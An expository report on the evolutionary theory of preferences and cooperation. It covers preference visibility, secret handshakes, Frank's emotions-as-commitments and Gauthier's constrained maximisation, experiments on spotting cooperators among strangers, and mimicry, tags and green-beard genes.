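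If people care only about outcomes, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable only when preferences are fully visible. If p, the probability of observing an opponent's preferences, is below 1, residents who tolerate some defection lose out to mutants who defect a little, and residents who tolerate none stop cooperating as soon as any defectors appear. Because stable cooperation depends on exact indifference and perfect observation of preferences, this result gives little reason to expect cooperation in a real population.

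### When nobody can see anyone's preferences

When preferences are never visible (p = 0), a mutant can't gain from how others respond to her, because they don't know she is a mutant. She can't treat other mutants differently either. Everyone faces the same mixture of opponents and must use one strategy against all of them.

A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Otherwise, some action would earn more against the prevailing mixture than the residents do, and a fitness-maximiser could enter and choose it without anyone reacting to her arrival. All strict equilibria are stable, including bad ones. In the coordination game, mutants who want to play A with each other have to play A with everyone. If they are 1% of a population of B-players, they average 0.06 while the residents average 2.03.

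Two papers from 2001 had reached similar conclusions. One of them, Ok and Vega-Redondo's *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied which preferences survive when fitter types grow faster and small groups from a larger population interact. In many environments, people who care only about their own material payoff take over if preferences are invisible. An earlier version also covered the visible case, where such people can lose ground to others who care about how they do relative to their group. Group size matters, as population size did for Huck and Oechssler's revengeful responders.

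Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, in the other 2001 paper, drew a conclusion about behaviour instead of preferences. According to Gamba's *On the Evolution of Preferences* (2011), they found that stable distributions of invisible preferences can support only Nash equilibria of the fitness game. People then act as if they wanted to maximise fitness, whether or not they want to. In a prisoner's dilemma with hidden types, a person who cares only about fitness and a person who finds cooperation distasteful both defect and do equally well, so selection favours neither.

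*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) extends the argument to beliefs. In its model, agents inherit a possibly wrong view of how the game works and learn within it. Residents with a correct view cannot have lower fitness than entrants with a mistaken one if each must play a single strategy against the same distribution of opponents.

These results assume random pairing, and private preferences can depart from fitness when players tend to meet their own type. They also assume that people correctly anticipate how others behave. Gamba drops that second assumption in a three-move game. The first player can stop, which gives her 1 and the second player 0, or pass. If she passes, the second player can stop, which gives her 0 and him 2, or pass. If he passes, the first player can stop, which gives her 3 and him 1, or pass, which gives her 2 and him 4. Altruists, who want the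 largest total, always pass. Selfish players in Gamba's model believe that others are unlikely to pass, so they stop at their first opportunity. They therefore never learn what would have happened if they had passed, and they remain pessimistic.

If a fraction q of the population is altruistic and everyone is equally likely to play either role, altruists average 3q and selfish people 0.5 + q. Altruists therefore do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population, even though nobody can see who they are. This happens because selfish people misunderstand how altruists behave. In a population of altruists, a selfish person who understood their behavior would get 3 when moving first and 4 when moving second, an average of 3.5, while the altruists got 3. This is an exception to the rule that hidden altruism loses, but it lasts only as long as selfish people neither experiment nor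 learn from others that they could do better.

### A ten per cent chance of recognition

When p is small, outcomes that are not Nash equilibria remain unstable, as they are at p = 0, because a fitness-maximiser can still upset them when opponents rarely observe her preferences. But Dekel and colleagues found that inefficient strict equilibria can lose their stability as soon as p rises above zero.

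Take a population of B-players in the coordination game, and let indifferent mutants enter who play A when they recognise one of their own and B otherwise. Against residents they always play B and get 2. When two mutants meet, there are three possibilities:

- Both recognise each other, with probability p². Each plays A and gets 6.
- Only one recognises the other, with probability 2p(1 − p). She plays A and gets 0, while the other plays B and gets 5, so they average 2.5.
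- Neither recognises the other, with probability (1 − p)². Each gets 2.

A mutant's expected fitness against another mutant is therefore

6p² + 5p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + p + 3p²

which exceeds 2 for every p above zero. At p = 0.1, mutants get 2.13 from each other. They get exactly what residents get from everyone else, so they have higher fitness however few they are.

The same handshake does less well in the standing prisoner's dilemma. In a population of defectors, mutants who cooperate when they recognise each other get 0.6 − 0.2p + 0.5p² from meeting each other, while residents get 0.6.

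| Probability of recognition (p) | Mutants with each other, coordination game (residents get 2) | Mutants with each other, prisoner's dilemma (residents get 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.13 | 0.585 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 2.88 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.17 | 0.705 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |

The results differ because of matches where only one mutant recognises the other, which are much more common than mutual recognition when p is small. In these matches, the two mutants average 2.5 in the coordination game, more than the residents' 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, one gets 0 and the other 1, so they average 0.5, less than the residents' 0.6. Mutual defection is therefore stable up to p = 0.4 and unstable above that. Since mutual cooperation is unstable at any p below 1, neither outcome is stable between 0.4 and 1.

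Other prisoner's dilemmas behave more like the coordination game. If the payoff from defecting against a cooperator were 1.3 instead of 1, two mutants would average 0.65 when only one recognised the other, and mutual defection would be unstable at any positive p. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) gives an example of this kind, in which the only equilibrium of the fitness game is unstable unless preferences are completely invisible.

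The advantage in these examples can be extremely small. At p = 0.1, a mutant gains 0.13 in a match with another mutant and nothing in any other match. If mutants are 1% of the population, their average fitness is only 0.0013 higher than the residents', and they would lose this advantage if recognising others reduced their fitness by more than that. While they are rare, mutants also take about thirty times as long to double their share at p = 0.1 as at p = 1, and the rarer they are, the longer it takes. In a finite population, they would probably spread or die out by chance long before selection had much effect.

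### Signals that can be wrong

In Dekel and colleagues' model, a player either sees her opponent's preferences accurately or sees nothing, so she never mistakes a resident for a mutant. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this assumption matters, because all strict equilibria are stable if the signal players receive is almost uninformative, no matter how often they receive it. The working-paper version, *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015), attributes the fragility of strict equilibria to the assumption that there is no risk of error.

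The coordination game makes it possible to see what errors do. Suppose every player receives a reading of the opponent's type. With probability r the reading is correct, and otherwise it shows the type of someone picked at random from the population. When a mutant's reading says "mutant" and mutants are rare, the chance that it is correct is about r. If she acts on it and plays A, she sometimes does so against a resident and gets 0 instead of 2. Per mutant in the population, she gains r + 3r² from matches with her own kind and loses 2(1 − r) from mistakes about residents. The handshake pays only if

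r + 3r² > 2(1 − r)

which requires r above about 0.46. If players received readings only some of the time, r would have to be higher still. Below 0.46 the inefficient equilibrium survives at any frequency of readings, in line with Pardo's theorem.

In this example false alarms become rarer as mutants do, which favours the mutants. Suppose instead that a mutant always recognises other mutants but also mistakes 1% of residents for mutants, however few mutants there are. She then loses an average of 0.02 per match with a resident and gains 4 in each match with a mutant. The handshake gives mutants an advantage only if they make up more than about 0.5% of the population. A smaller group dies out, so the equilibrium resists small enough groups of mutants even though recognition is nearly perfect.

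The two results are compatible because a signal can be weak in different ways. A rare but reliable signal of someone's preferences can destabilize an inefficient equilibrium, while a frequent but unreliable one may not. Impressions of strangers seem closer to the unreliable kind, so the instability at very small p seems to reflect the model's assumption of an error-free signal more than the behavior of actual populations.

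### Why some games have no stable outcome

At p = 1, an outcome must be efficient to be stable. The efficient outcome is not guaranteed to be stable, however, and when it isn't, the game has no stable outcome.

For example, two people meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go ahead or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes gets 3 and the one who waits gets 1. If both go or both wait, they get nothing. If both use the same strategy, they do best by each going with probability 1/2, which gives each an average of 1. Since a stable outcome must be efficient, this is the only outcome that could be stable.

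But people choose at random only when they are indifferent between the actions, so residents, whatever their preferences, must be indifferent between going and waiting when the other person goes half the time. If a mutant enters who also goes half the time, waiting every time is a best reply for a resident who sees her. If residents respond this way, she gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5, while residents get 1 from each other. No outcome is stable, because a handshake can upset every inefficient outcome and this mutant can upset the efficient one if residents always wait for her.

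Residents do not have to accommodate the mutant, since they could just as well continue to randomise. But as with the handshake, the definition of stability requires them to do well in every nearby equilibrium, including the one in which they accommodate the mutant. Although a weaker requirement would leave more games with a stable outcome, the proof that stable outcomes are efficient would then fail.

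### Buyers, sellers and other fixed roles

Efficiency is also less simple when players have different roles. Tu and Juang extend the model to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers or employers and employees, each with its own preferences. When preferences are fully visible, every match in a stable population must be *Pareto-efficient*: no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutants who appear in several populations at once can act like a coalition without anyone organising it.

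Coalitions of this sort are a greater threat to stability when there are more roles. A Pareto-efficient strict equilibrium is always stable with two populations, but with three or more it may not be, even if every joint deviation hurts at least one of those who take part. A mutant that loses in matches with one set of partners can recover the loss in matches with another. Tu and Juang rule this out by requiring that any joint change of actions by a group of players lowers the group's total fitness.

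Slightly imperfect visibility weakens the result further. A change may be Pareto-improving because sellers gain and buyers are no worse off. If mutants sometimes fail to recognise each other, their attempts at the change will occasionally go wrong, and buyers have no gain to offset the loss. An outcome that gives sellers less fitness than they could have can therefore survive. But when almost everyone is visible, an outcome can't survive if some change would make every player strictly better off.

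### Preferences that depend on whom one is facing

Residents in these models don't change their behavior when mutants arrive, perform a handshake and prosper, because they have no preferences about mutants as such. Herold and Kuzmics doubt that people are this indifferent. They cite an experiment by Gary Charness and David Levine in which wages depended partly on a firm's choice and partly on luck. Workers reacted differently to the same wage depending on whether it came from a stingy firm with good luck or a generous firm with bad luck.

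Herold and Kuzmics therefore let a person's preferences over outcomes depend on the opponent's type, but otherwise keep Dekel and colleagues' model. Residents can now treat their own kind one way and do their best to harm everyone else. A mutant who meets such residents gets no more than her *minmax* fitness, the most a player can secure when the opponent tries to minimize it. This is 0.6 in the standing prisoner's dilemma and 0.75 at the doorway, where residents can enforce it by going ahead three-quarters of the time. Any symmetric outcome that gives residents more than their minmax fitness is stable if visibility is perfect or nearly so.

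The doorway game thus has stable outcomes, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma no longer needs perfect visibility. Suppose residents want to cooperate with their own kind and defect against anyone else, and that they cooperate when they can't see whom they are facing, since it is almost certainly another resident. In the standing game, the best a mutant can do is defect, which gives her 0.6 when a resident recognises her and 1 otherwise. If residents recognise her with probability p, her average is 1 − 0.4p, which is below the residents' 0.9 whenever p is above 1/4.

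The same hostility can protect much worse arrangements. Residents who cooperate with each other only 69% of the time earn about 0.7, yet they also resist invasion if they punish all mutants, including those who would have cooperated fully. Visible preferences lead to efficiency only if residents do not discriminate against mutants. If residents can discriminate, the theory no longer predicts which outcome a population will reach.

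Discriminators still have to recognize their own kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, they don't need to identify a stranger's exact preferences, only whether she is one of them. But a mutant who could pass for a resident could defect against residents who cooperate with it. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) lets the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences over outcomes, and finds that stable populations still generally play only efficient outcomes. However, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of deceiving naive opponents.

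## Cooperators who can be recognised: the models of Frank and Gauthier

Herold and Kuzmics's residents can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if they recognise outsiders more than a quarter of the time. The economist Robert Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier had already based theories of cooperation on recognition in the 1980s. Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and anger benefit the people who have them because others can detect these emotions. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be someone who cooperates with other cooperators. Both theories fail if people can't tell who will cooperate, and psychologists have since tested how well strangers can do this.

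### Emotions as commitments

Frank (1988), in *Passions within Reason*, imagines that Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. If Smith took it, Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to make an example of Smith. If Jones cares only about money, Smith can steal the briefcase safely. If Smith knows that Jones would be angry enough to give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to get it back, he leaves the briefcase alone. Jones's anger then costs him nothing, like the taste for revenge in the ultimatum game.

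The same reasoning applies to trust. Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, retells Frank's example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. The one who cooks could exaggerate what the food cost, and the one who keeps the books could falsify the accounts. If both care only about money, they either never open the restaurant or open it and cheat each other. A friend who would feel terrible about cheating makes a better partner, provided the other friend knows this. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people have good reason to trust someone who they know blushes when lying. Joseph Harrington (1989) published a comment on the article under the same title, and Frank (1989) replied.

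A conscience has disadvantages because it also influences people when nobody is watching. People tip in restaurants they will never visit again and give anonymously to charity. Ridley describes such acts as a drawback of having moral sentiments. Someone who could switch guilt off whenever it was useless would save the tip, but could also switch it off when alone with a partner's money. Ridley considers a cynic's reply that honesty is then only a self-interested way to gain trust. This reply conflates what people want with what raises their fitness. The benefits of being trusted may explain why guilt survived, but the person who leaves the tip isn't thinking about them.

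Ridley also mentions patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who lost their emotions after damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their intelligence and memory remained normal, but they could not keep jobs and became severely indecisive. This is good evidence that people need emotions to run their lives, but weaker evidence for the commitment theory, which predicts that other people would stop trusting these patients.

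Frank traced the basic idea to Schelling and credited George Akerlof, Jack Hirshleifer, Amartya Sen and Gauthier with developing it before him. He thought none of them had dealt with whether and how other people can notice a disposition, a question on which the idea depends. He saw his own contribution as showing that an answer seemed possible.

### When it costs something to look

Suppose a population contains cooperators, who never cheat, and defectors, who always do. People choose their partners if they can tell the types apart. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, in which a defector paired with a cooperator gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

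If everyone can see everyone else's type without losing any payoff, cooperators pair with each other and get 0.9 each, which leaves defectors to pair with each other and get 0.6. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's model, gives the example of a population in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors die out in such a population.

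If people cannot tell cooperators from defectors, pairing is random and a conscience only puts its holder at a disadvantage. Cooperators then die out, as in the basic evolutionary model.

In an intermediate case, a cooperator can reliably find another cooperator, but only by spending 0.18 on checking people's characters. A cooperator who checks gets 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. One who doesn't check takes whoever comes along and gets 0.9h on average, where h is the share of the population that cooperates. The two payoffs are equal when h is 80%.

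When cooperators make up less than 80% of the population, they do better by checking their partners. They get 0.72, while defectors, who can pair only with each other, get 0.6, so cooperators become more common. Above 80%, cooperators do better without checking, so they stop. At 90%, for example, a cooperator who pairs with anyone gets 0.81. But a defector now meets a cooperator nine times in ten and gets 0.96, so defectors become more common. Selection therefore pushes the population back towards 80% cooperators, and the two types coexist indefinitely.

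Defectors survive here because cooperators are so successful that they become the majority. Investigating people is then a waste of effort, and a few defectors can exploit the resulting trust. Cooperators get a payoff of about 0.72, but they would get 0.9 if there were no defectors and nobody had to investigate.

If checking lowers a cooperator's payoff by c, the stable share of cooperators is 1 − c/0.9. Defectors make up 10% of the population when c is 0.09 and 20% when it is 0.18. Living Economics likewise concludes that a higher c means more defectors. When c reaches 0.3, a third of the population defects, and a cooperator who checks ends up with 0.6, no more than a defector gets from another defector. If c rises any further, cooperators disappear, so the share of defectors jumps from a third to 100%.

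The analysis so far assumes that checking reduces a cooperator's payoff by the same amount however rare cooperators are. This understates the burden on a cooperator in a population of cheats, who may have to investigate dozens of people before finding a partner. Suppose instead that each investigation reduces the payoff by 0.03. If a fraction h of the population cooperates, a cooperator investigates 1/h people on average and gets 0.9 − 0.03/h. This exceeds the defectors' 0.6 only if more than 10% of the population cooperates. Cooperators die out if they start below that threshold, but above it they spread until they make up about 97% of the population, when they stop checking. Checking can therefore sustain cooperators once they are established, but it may not explain how they got established.

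### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier came to the same problem from moral philosophy. Thomas Hobbes had imagined a "Foole" who accepts that it is rational to make agreements but asks why he should keep them when breaking them would benefit him more. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) answers by comparing two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for himself. A *constrained maximiser* gives up the gain from cheating to reach a fair outcome that benefits everyone involved, if she thinks the others will probably do the same. Otherwise, she acts as selfishly as a straightforward maximiser.

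A constrained maximiser differs from a straightforward maximiser who thinks ahead. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both may cooperate for many rounds to keep their partners cooperating. In a round known to be the last, the straightforward maximiser defects, but the constrained maximiser still cooperates if she believes that her partner is a constrained maximiser too.

Suppose first that everyone's disposition is completely transparent. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments that Gauthier contrasts. The first favours straightforward maximisation on the grounds that, whatever the chance that others will cooperate, a person who is ready to exploit them gets more than one who isn't. Gauthier rejects this argument and endorses the second, in which the chance that others will cooperate depends on the person's own disposition. If others can see that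 a straightforward maximiser would exploit them, they won't give him the opportunity. He can then count on the payoff from mutual defection, while a constrained maximiser gets the payoff from cooperation whenever she meets another constrained maximiser.

Gauthier calls real people *translucent* rather than transparent, because others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but still make mistakes. Whether constraint is advantageous then depends on how often each kind of mistake happens.

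### How accurate people need to be

Let the payoff be 1 for exploiting someone, u₂ for mutual cooperation, u₁ for mutual non-cooperation and 0 for being exploited, with 1 > u₂ > u₁ > 0. A share r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, the straightforward one exploits the constrained one with probability q. In all other cases nobody cooperates and each gets u₁.

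Both types can therefore expect u₁ plus or minus something. The constrained maximiser gains u₂ − u₁ when she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses u₁ when somebody exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is

u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁

The straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u₁ whenever he exploits someone, which happens with probability rq. His expected payoff is

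u₁ + rq(1 − u₁)

Hers is higher when rp(u₂ − u₁) is greater than rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁. Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/[r(u₂ − u₁)]

The left-hand side measures how much more often constrained maximisers cooperate with each other than they are exploited by a cheat. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains from exploiting someone with what two people gain from cooperating. It always exceeds 1, because exploiting is worth more than cooperating. The second term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to cheats, and it grows without limit as constrained maximisers become rare.

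If u₂ = 2/3 and u₁ = 1/3, the right-hand side simplifies to (r + 1)/r. The table gives the value that p/q must exceed for these payoffs and for those of the standing game, where u₂ = 0.9 and u₁ = 0.6.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | u₂ = 2/3, u₁ = 1/3 | Standing game |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.01 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.33 |
| 10% | 11 | 19.3 |
| 1% | 101 | 199 |

Consider the payoffs in the middle column, in a population where half the people are constrained maximisers and the other half are cheats. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, they do better than cheats as long as cheats exploit them in no more than 30% of their encounters. If only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximiser, that limit falls below 1%.

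Gauthier asks which disposition a rational person would choose, but the same condition describes selection if the payoffs are fitness. If p/q is 3 and the payoffs are those in the middle column, constrained maximisers do better when they make up more than half the population and worse when they make up less. Whichever type is more common at the start therefore takes over.

With costly scrutiny, by contrast, defectors could always invade when nearly everyone cooperated. The results differ because Gauthier's p and q stay fixed, whereas people stop costly scrutiny when defectors are rare. If constrained maximisers also became less careful when defectors were rare, q would rise and a few defectors could survive among them. When cooperators are rare, however, the two approaches agree that conditional cooperators have little chance if finding a partner takes time and effort. Mutants with a secret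 handshake avoid this problem because they recognise each other reliably and lose nothing to the residents, but translucent people can't recognise each other reliably.

### Whether a good disposition makes an act rational

Suppose the condition holds and someone has become a constrained maximiser. Her partner has judged her trustworthy, handed over the accounts and gone home. If she cheats now, she gets 1 instead of u₂, and her disposition has already earned her the partner's trust. Why would it be rational for her not to cheat?

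Gauthier's critics say he has shown, at most, that someone can benefit from being the kind of person who sometimes acts irrationally. Some causal decision theorists take the same view of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Frank repeats a story of Schelling's that shows why the problem is hard to avoid. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but he fears she will go to the police. She promises not to, but both know that she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free, so he reluctantly decides to kill her. Schelling's solution is for her to give him material for blackmail, such as a confession to a crime she has committed. She will then want to stay silent after her release, because he could expose her if she went to the police. Merely resolving to keep her word would not change the consequences of breaking it.

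Gauthier replies to critics that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have, even when a different act would have been better for the agent on that occasion. He also argues that a rational person can critically examine her own idea of what rationality requires, and has a reason to replace it if it shuts her out of profitable cooperation. *Is the Disposition of Constrained Maximization Chosen Rationally?* considers both arguments and also objects to an earlier step, arguing that rational agents will not necessarily choose the constrained disposition.

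The reply seems to justify too much. Jones was better off for being visibly vindictive, but suppose Smith misjudges him and takes the briefcase anyway. If an act is rational whenever it expresses a useful disposition, it is now rational for Jones to spend $300 to recover $200. Gauthier accepted a conclusion of this kind in a 1984 essay on deterrence, arguing that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it can be rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that one should keep promises.

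A narrower principle might avoid that conclusion. Perhaps it is rational to act on a disposition only when doing so leaves the agent better off than she would have been without the disposition. The constrained maximiser who keeps faith with an honest partner meets this condition, because she gets u₂, which is more than the u₁ she would have had if nobody trusted her. Jones does not meet it, because once he has to sue he is worse off than if he had never been vindictive. A critic who thinks that only the consequences of the present act matter would still object.

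Frank doesn't need to settle any of this. He uses "rational" and "selfish" to mean the same thing, so he readily calls Jones's lawsuit irrational. His cooperator doesn't cheat because she would feel guilty if she did, and selection depends on how well guilt-prone people do over a lifetime compared with others. Constrained maximisers could spread in the same way even if the critics are right that some of their acts are irrational. Both accounts require people who are good at recognising each other.

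### Can strangers tell who will cooperate?

Binmore (2006), a game theorist who sides with Hobbes, is tired of the suggestion that people reliably signal their strategic dispositions, a matter he had thought was closed. He points out that Gauthier proposed the idea before Frank did, and he traces the wider argument back to Joseph Butler's 1726 attempt to refute Hobbes.

Frank tested this idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. According to *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016), 99 people met in groups of three strangers and talked for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each person played once with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. Mutual cooperation paid each player $2 and mutual defection paid each $1. If only one defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator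 got nothing. Anyone who intended to defect had good reason to seem friendly, but the 198 predictions were still more accurate than chance.

Guesses can be right more than 50% of the time by chance. If three-quarters of the players cooperate, someone who knows nothing about them can be right 75% of the time by always predicting cooperation. Researchers therefore calculate how many correct guesses to expect by chance, given the overall rates of cooperation and of predicted cooperation, and test whether people do better than that.

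The players could also make promises. In a companion paper with the same payoffs, *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) kept everyone's choices secret by paying each player a single sum that combined the results of both games with a random amount. When players could make unenforceable promises, 29% of the economics students and 26% of the others defected, compared with 72% and 47% when promises were forbidden. The researchers recorded several of the conversations in which promises were allowed, and everyone in them promised to cooperate, so the promise alone couldn't distinguish future cooperators from future defectors. If people told them apart, they must have used something else, perhaps the way the promise was made.

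Sparks and colleagues combined this experiment with five others, including three of their own. In all six, players learned what the game would be and then talked for between 10 and 30 minutes. Accuracy was measured by an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). One of the new experiments, which used the largest groups, found no accuracy (0.90), while another, in which players later learned each other's choices, found a ratio of 4.0. Players also expected more cooperation than they got.

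People can recognise cooperators a little, but a rough calculation suggests not well enough for Gauthier's argument. Suppose that constrained maximisers trust 80% of the cooperators they meet. With an odds ratio of 2.19, they also trust about 65% of the defectors. If their judgements are independent, two constrained maximisers trust each other 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so p is 0.64. A defector can exploit a constrained maximiser whenever she trusts him, so q is 0.65 and p/q is about 1. The standing game requires p/q to be at least 1.33, even when almost everyone is a constrained maximiser. Making constrained maximisers more or less trusting can't raise p/q above about 1.01, or above 1.24 if the odds ratio is at the top of the confidence interval.

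This calculation applies to strangers who have talked for half an hour at most, whereas two friends opening a restaurant have had years to observe each other. One of the six studies, by the economist Jeannette Brosig, happened to include a few people who already knew their partners, and all of them predicted correctly. There were too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that cooperators recognise each other more through acquaintance than through faces. They may also have relied on what they remembered of each other's past behaviour, which is closer to reputation than to a visible emotion.

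Strangers who talk without knowing that a game will follow seem unable to tell who will cooperate. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about a prisoner's dilemma. Two-thirds of the choices were cooperative. The students earned a dollar for each correct guess about how the others had treated them, and they got 109 of 206 right, about the 108 expected by chance. People who watched the conversations on video did little better. An earlier experiment had linked selfish choices to crossed arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands, but here these gestures didn't predict what people did or what others expected of them.

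The students mostly seem to have assumed that others would do as they had done. In 87% of cases, their guess about a partner matched their own earlier choice towards that partner. Once the researchers allowed for this, students were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored high on a measure of psychopathy, perhaps because those partners were more charming. Defectors may have given clues that the students missed, since the students had no reason to look for any while they were talking. But the experiment is evidence against a sign as plain as a letter on the forehead, which people would notice without trying.

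Researchers also disagree about what the successful predictions mean. In biology, a *green beard* is a visible feature that goes with a cooperative disposition and lets cooperators find each other. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) accepts that people who can exchange promises face to face predict each other's choices better than chance, but disputes that this supports a green-beard explanation of human cooperation. A person can correctly guess what a partner will do today without detecting a lasting trait that selection could act on. Manson and colleagues note that most people in such experiments adjust to what they expect from the other person, rather than always cooperating or always defecting.

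In Frank's model, cooperators benefit by choosing each other as partners, and a correct prediction helps them only if they act on it. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports an experiment in which people could reject potential partners. Players more often rejected people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. The researchers had expected them to do no better than chance, with errors falling equally on both kinds of partner. If this result were typical, a cooperative disposition would make it harder to find a partner, and cooperators would lose the advantage on which Frank's explanation depends.

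## Mimicry, deception and the limits of visible commitment

In the models so far, people's ability to read each other is fixed. Dekel and colleagues' p stays the same as the population changes, and so do Gauthier's p and q. But anyone who gains by being taken for a cooperator gains by looking like one, and selection acts on appearance as well as on preferences. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson made this objection in 2011, in a passage that *Coevolution of deception and preferences* quotes. They wrote that tight lips or flashing eyes may reveal what a person feels, but that the link between feeling and facial expression itself evolved, and that mimicry is common among animals.

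### How a sign loses its value

A *mimic* shows the sign of a cooperator and then defects. If her sign is perfect, others treat her as they treat cooperators, so she loses nothing by defecting. In the standing prisoner's dilemma, the sign then goes through a cycle.

1. Everyone defects and gets 0.6. A few mutants use a new sign as a secret handshake. They get 0.6 from residents and 0.9 from each other, so they spread until nearly everyone cooperates.
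2. A mimic appears. She gets 1 from each cooperator she meets, while cooperators get 0.9 from one another, so mimics spread.
3. Trusting the sign becomes a losing policy. If a share h of the population are cooperators with the sign and a share m are mimics, a cooperator averages 0.9h + 0.6(1 − h − m). This is below 0.6 once m exceeds h/2, that is, once more than a third of those who carry the sign are mimics. From then on cooperators do worse than defectors with no sign at all, and everyone ends up back at 0.6.
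4. If the sign costs anything to display, the mimics who still carry it now do slightly worse than plain defectors, so the sign dies out too.
5. Mutants with a different sign can start the cycle again.

Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* covered the first two steps. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, followed the population through the whole cycle. They found that, in the limit of extremely rare mutations, people cooperate half the time on average. The 2001 journal version claims only that they cooperate a positive fraction of the time. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation sometimes lasted for long periods. Cooperation was most common when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator added little, although in some cases raising the payoff from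 exploitation increased cooperation.

### A race between new signs and copies

How much of the time cooperators stay ahead depends on how easily a population produces new signs. In *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, Traulsen and Nowak (2007) give every individual one of K tags, pictured as colours. A cooperator helps everyone with the same tag, giving up c of her own payoff each time to add b to the other person's. A defector helps nobody. Individuals compare payoffs in random pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally someone switches to a random tag and behaviour.

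In one simulated population of 50, red defectors replaced the red cooperators after about 1,200 of these comparisons. Cooperation did not return until about 4,500, this time with a blue tag, and blue defectors ended it at about 6,000. A long gap is expected because a lone cooperator with a new tag has nobody to cooperate with and so gains nothing. Her type has to become a little more common by luck before selection favours it.

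Let u be the rate of mutations that change behaviour but keep the tag, and v the rate of those that change both. The first kind turns a red cooperator into a red mimic, and the second can turn a red defector into a blue cooperator whom no defector can yet exploit. When mutations are rare and payoffs influence copying only slightly, cooperators are more common than defectors on average if

b/c > 1 + 2u/v

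If people are equally likely to switch to any other combination of tag and behaviour, v is K − 1 times as large as u, and the condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). Traulsen and Nowak explain this by comparing total payoffs. When cooperators and defectors share a tag, a cooperator gets b − c from a cooperator and −c from a defector, while a defector gets b from a cooperator and 0 from a defector. When their tags differ, two cooperators get b − c from each other and every other pairing yields nothing. The second case can arise K − 1 times as often, so its payoffs are multiplied by K − 1 and added to those of the first. Cooperators are ahead when their total, K(b − c) − c, exceeds the defectors' total, b.

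Help has to be worth three times what the helper gives up if there are two tags, but only one and a half times if there are five. In the standing game, where people with different tags would defect against each other, cooperators come out ahead by the same calculation if there are at least four tags.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain if separate genes control the tag and the behaviour. A defector then needs two mutations at once to become a cooperator with a new tag, while a cooperator needs only one to become a mimic. If ten genetic positions encode the tag, one encodes the behaviour, and each mutates with probability 0.001, the formula requires b to be about 200 times c.

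Very large populations are also unfavourable to cooperation because they always contain a few defectors with each possible tag, so any new group of cooperators already has mimics.

### Green-beard genes

Biologists encountered the problem of mimicry in a thought experiment by William Hamilton, which Richard Dawkins developed and named. A *green-beard gene* gives its carriers a visible label, makes them recognise the label on others, and makes them help those who have it. A mutation that removed the helping but kept the beard would spread by exploiting the helpers. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* gives the usual conclusion that the beard and the helping must come from one gene, or from genes so close together that offspring nearly always inherit both. Biologists therefore expected green beards to be rare or nonexistent, but *Selfish genetic elements* lists examples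 in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has some of the best-studied greenbeard genes, which give their carriers a recognizable label and make them help others with the same label. When food runs out, the amoeba's cells gather into a single body, in which some die to form a stalk and the rest survive as spores. Traulsen and Nowak describe one such gene, which makes cells stick to other cells that carry it. Sticking together is both the label and the help, so a cell cannot have one without the other.

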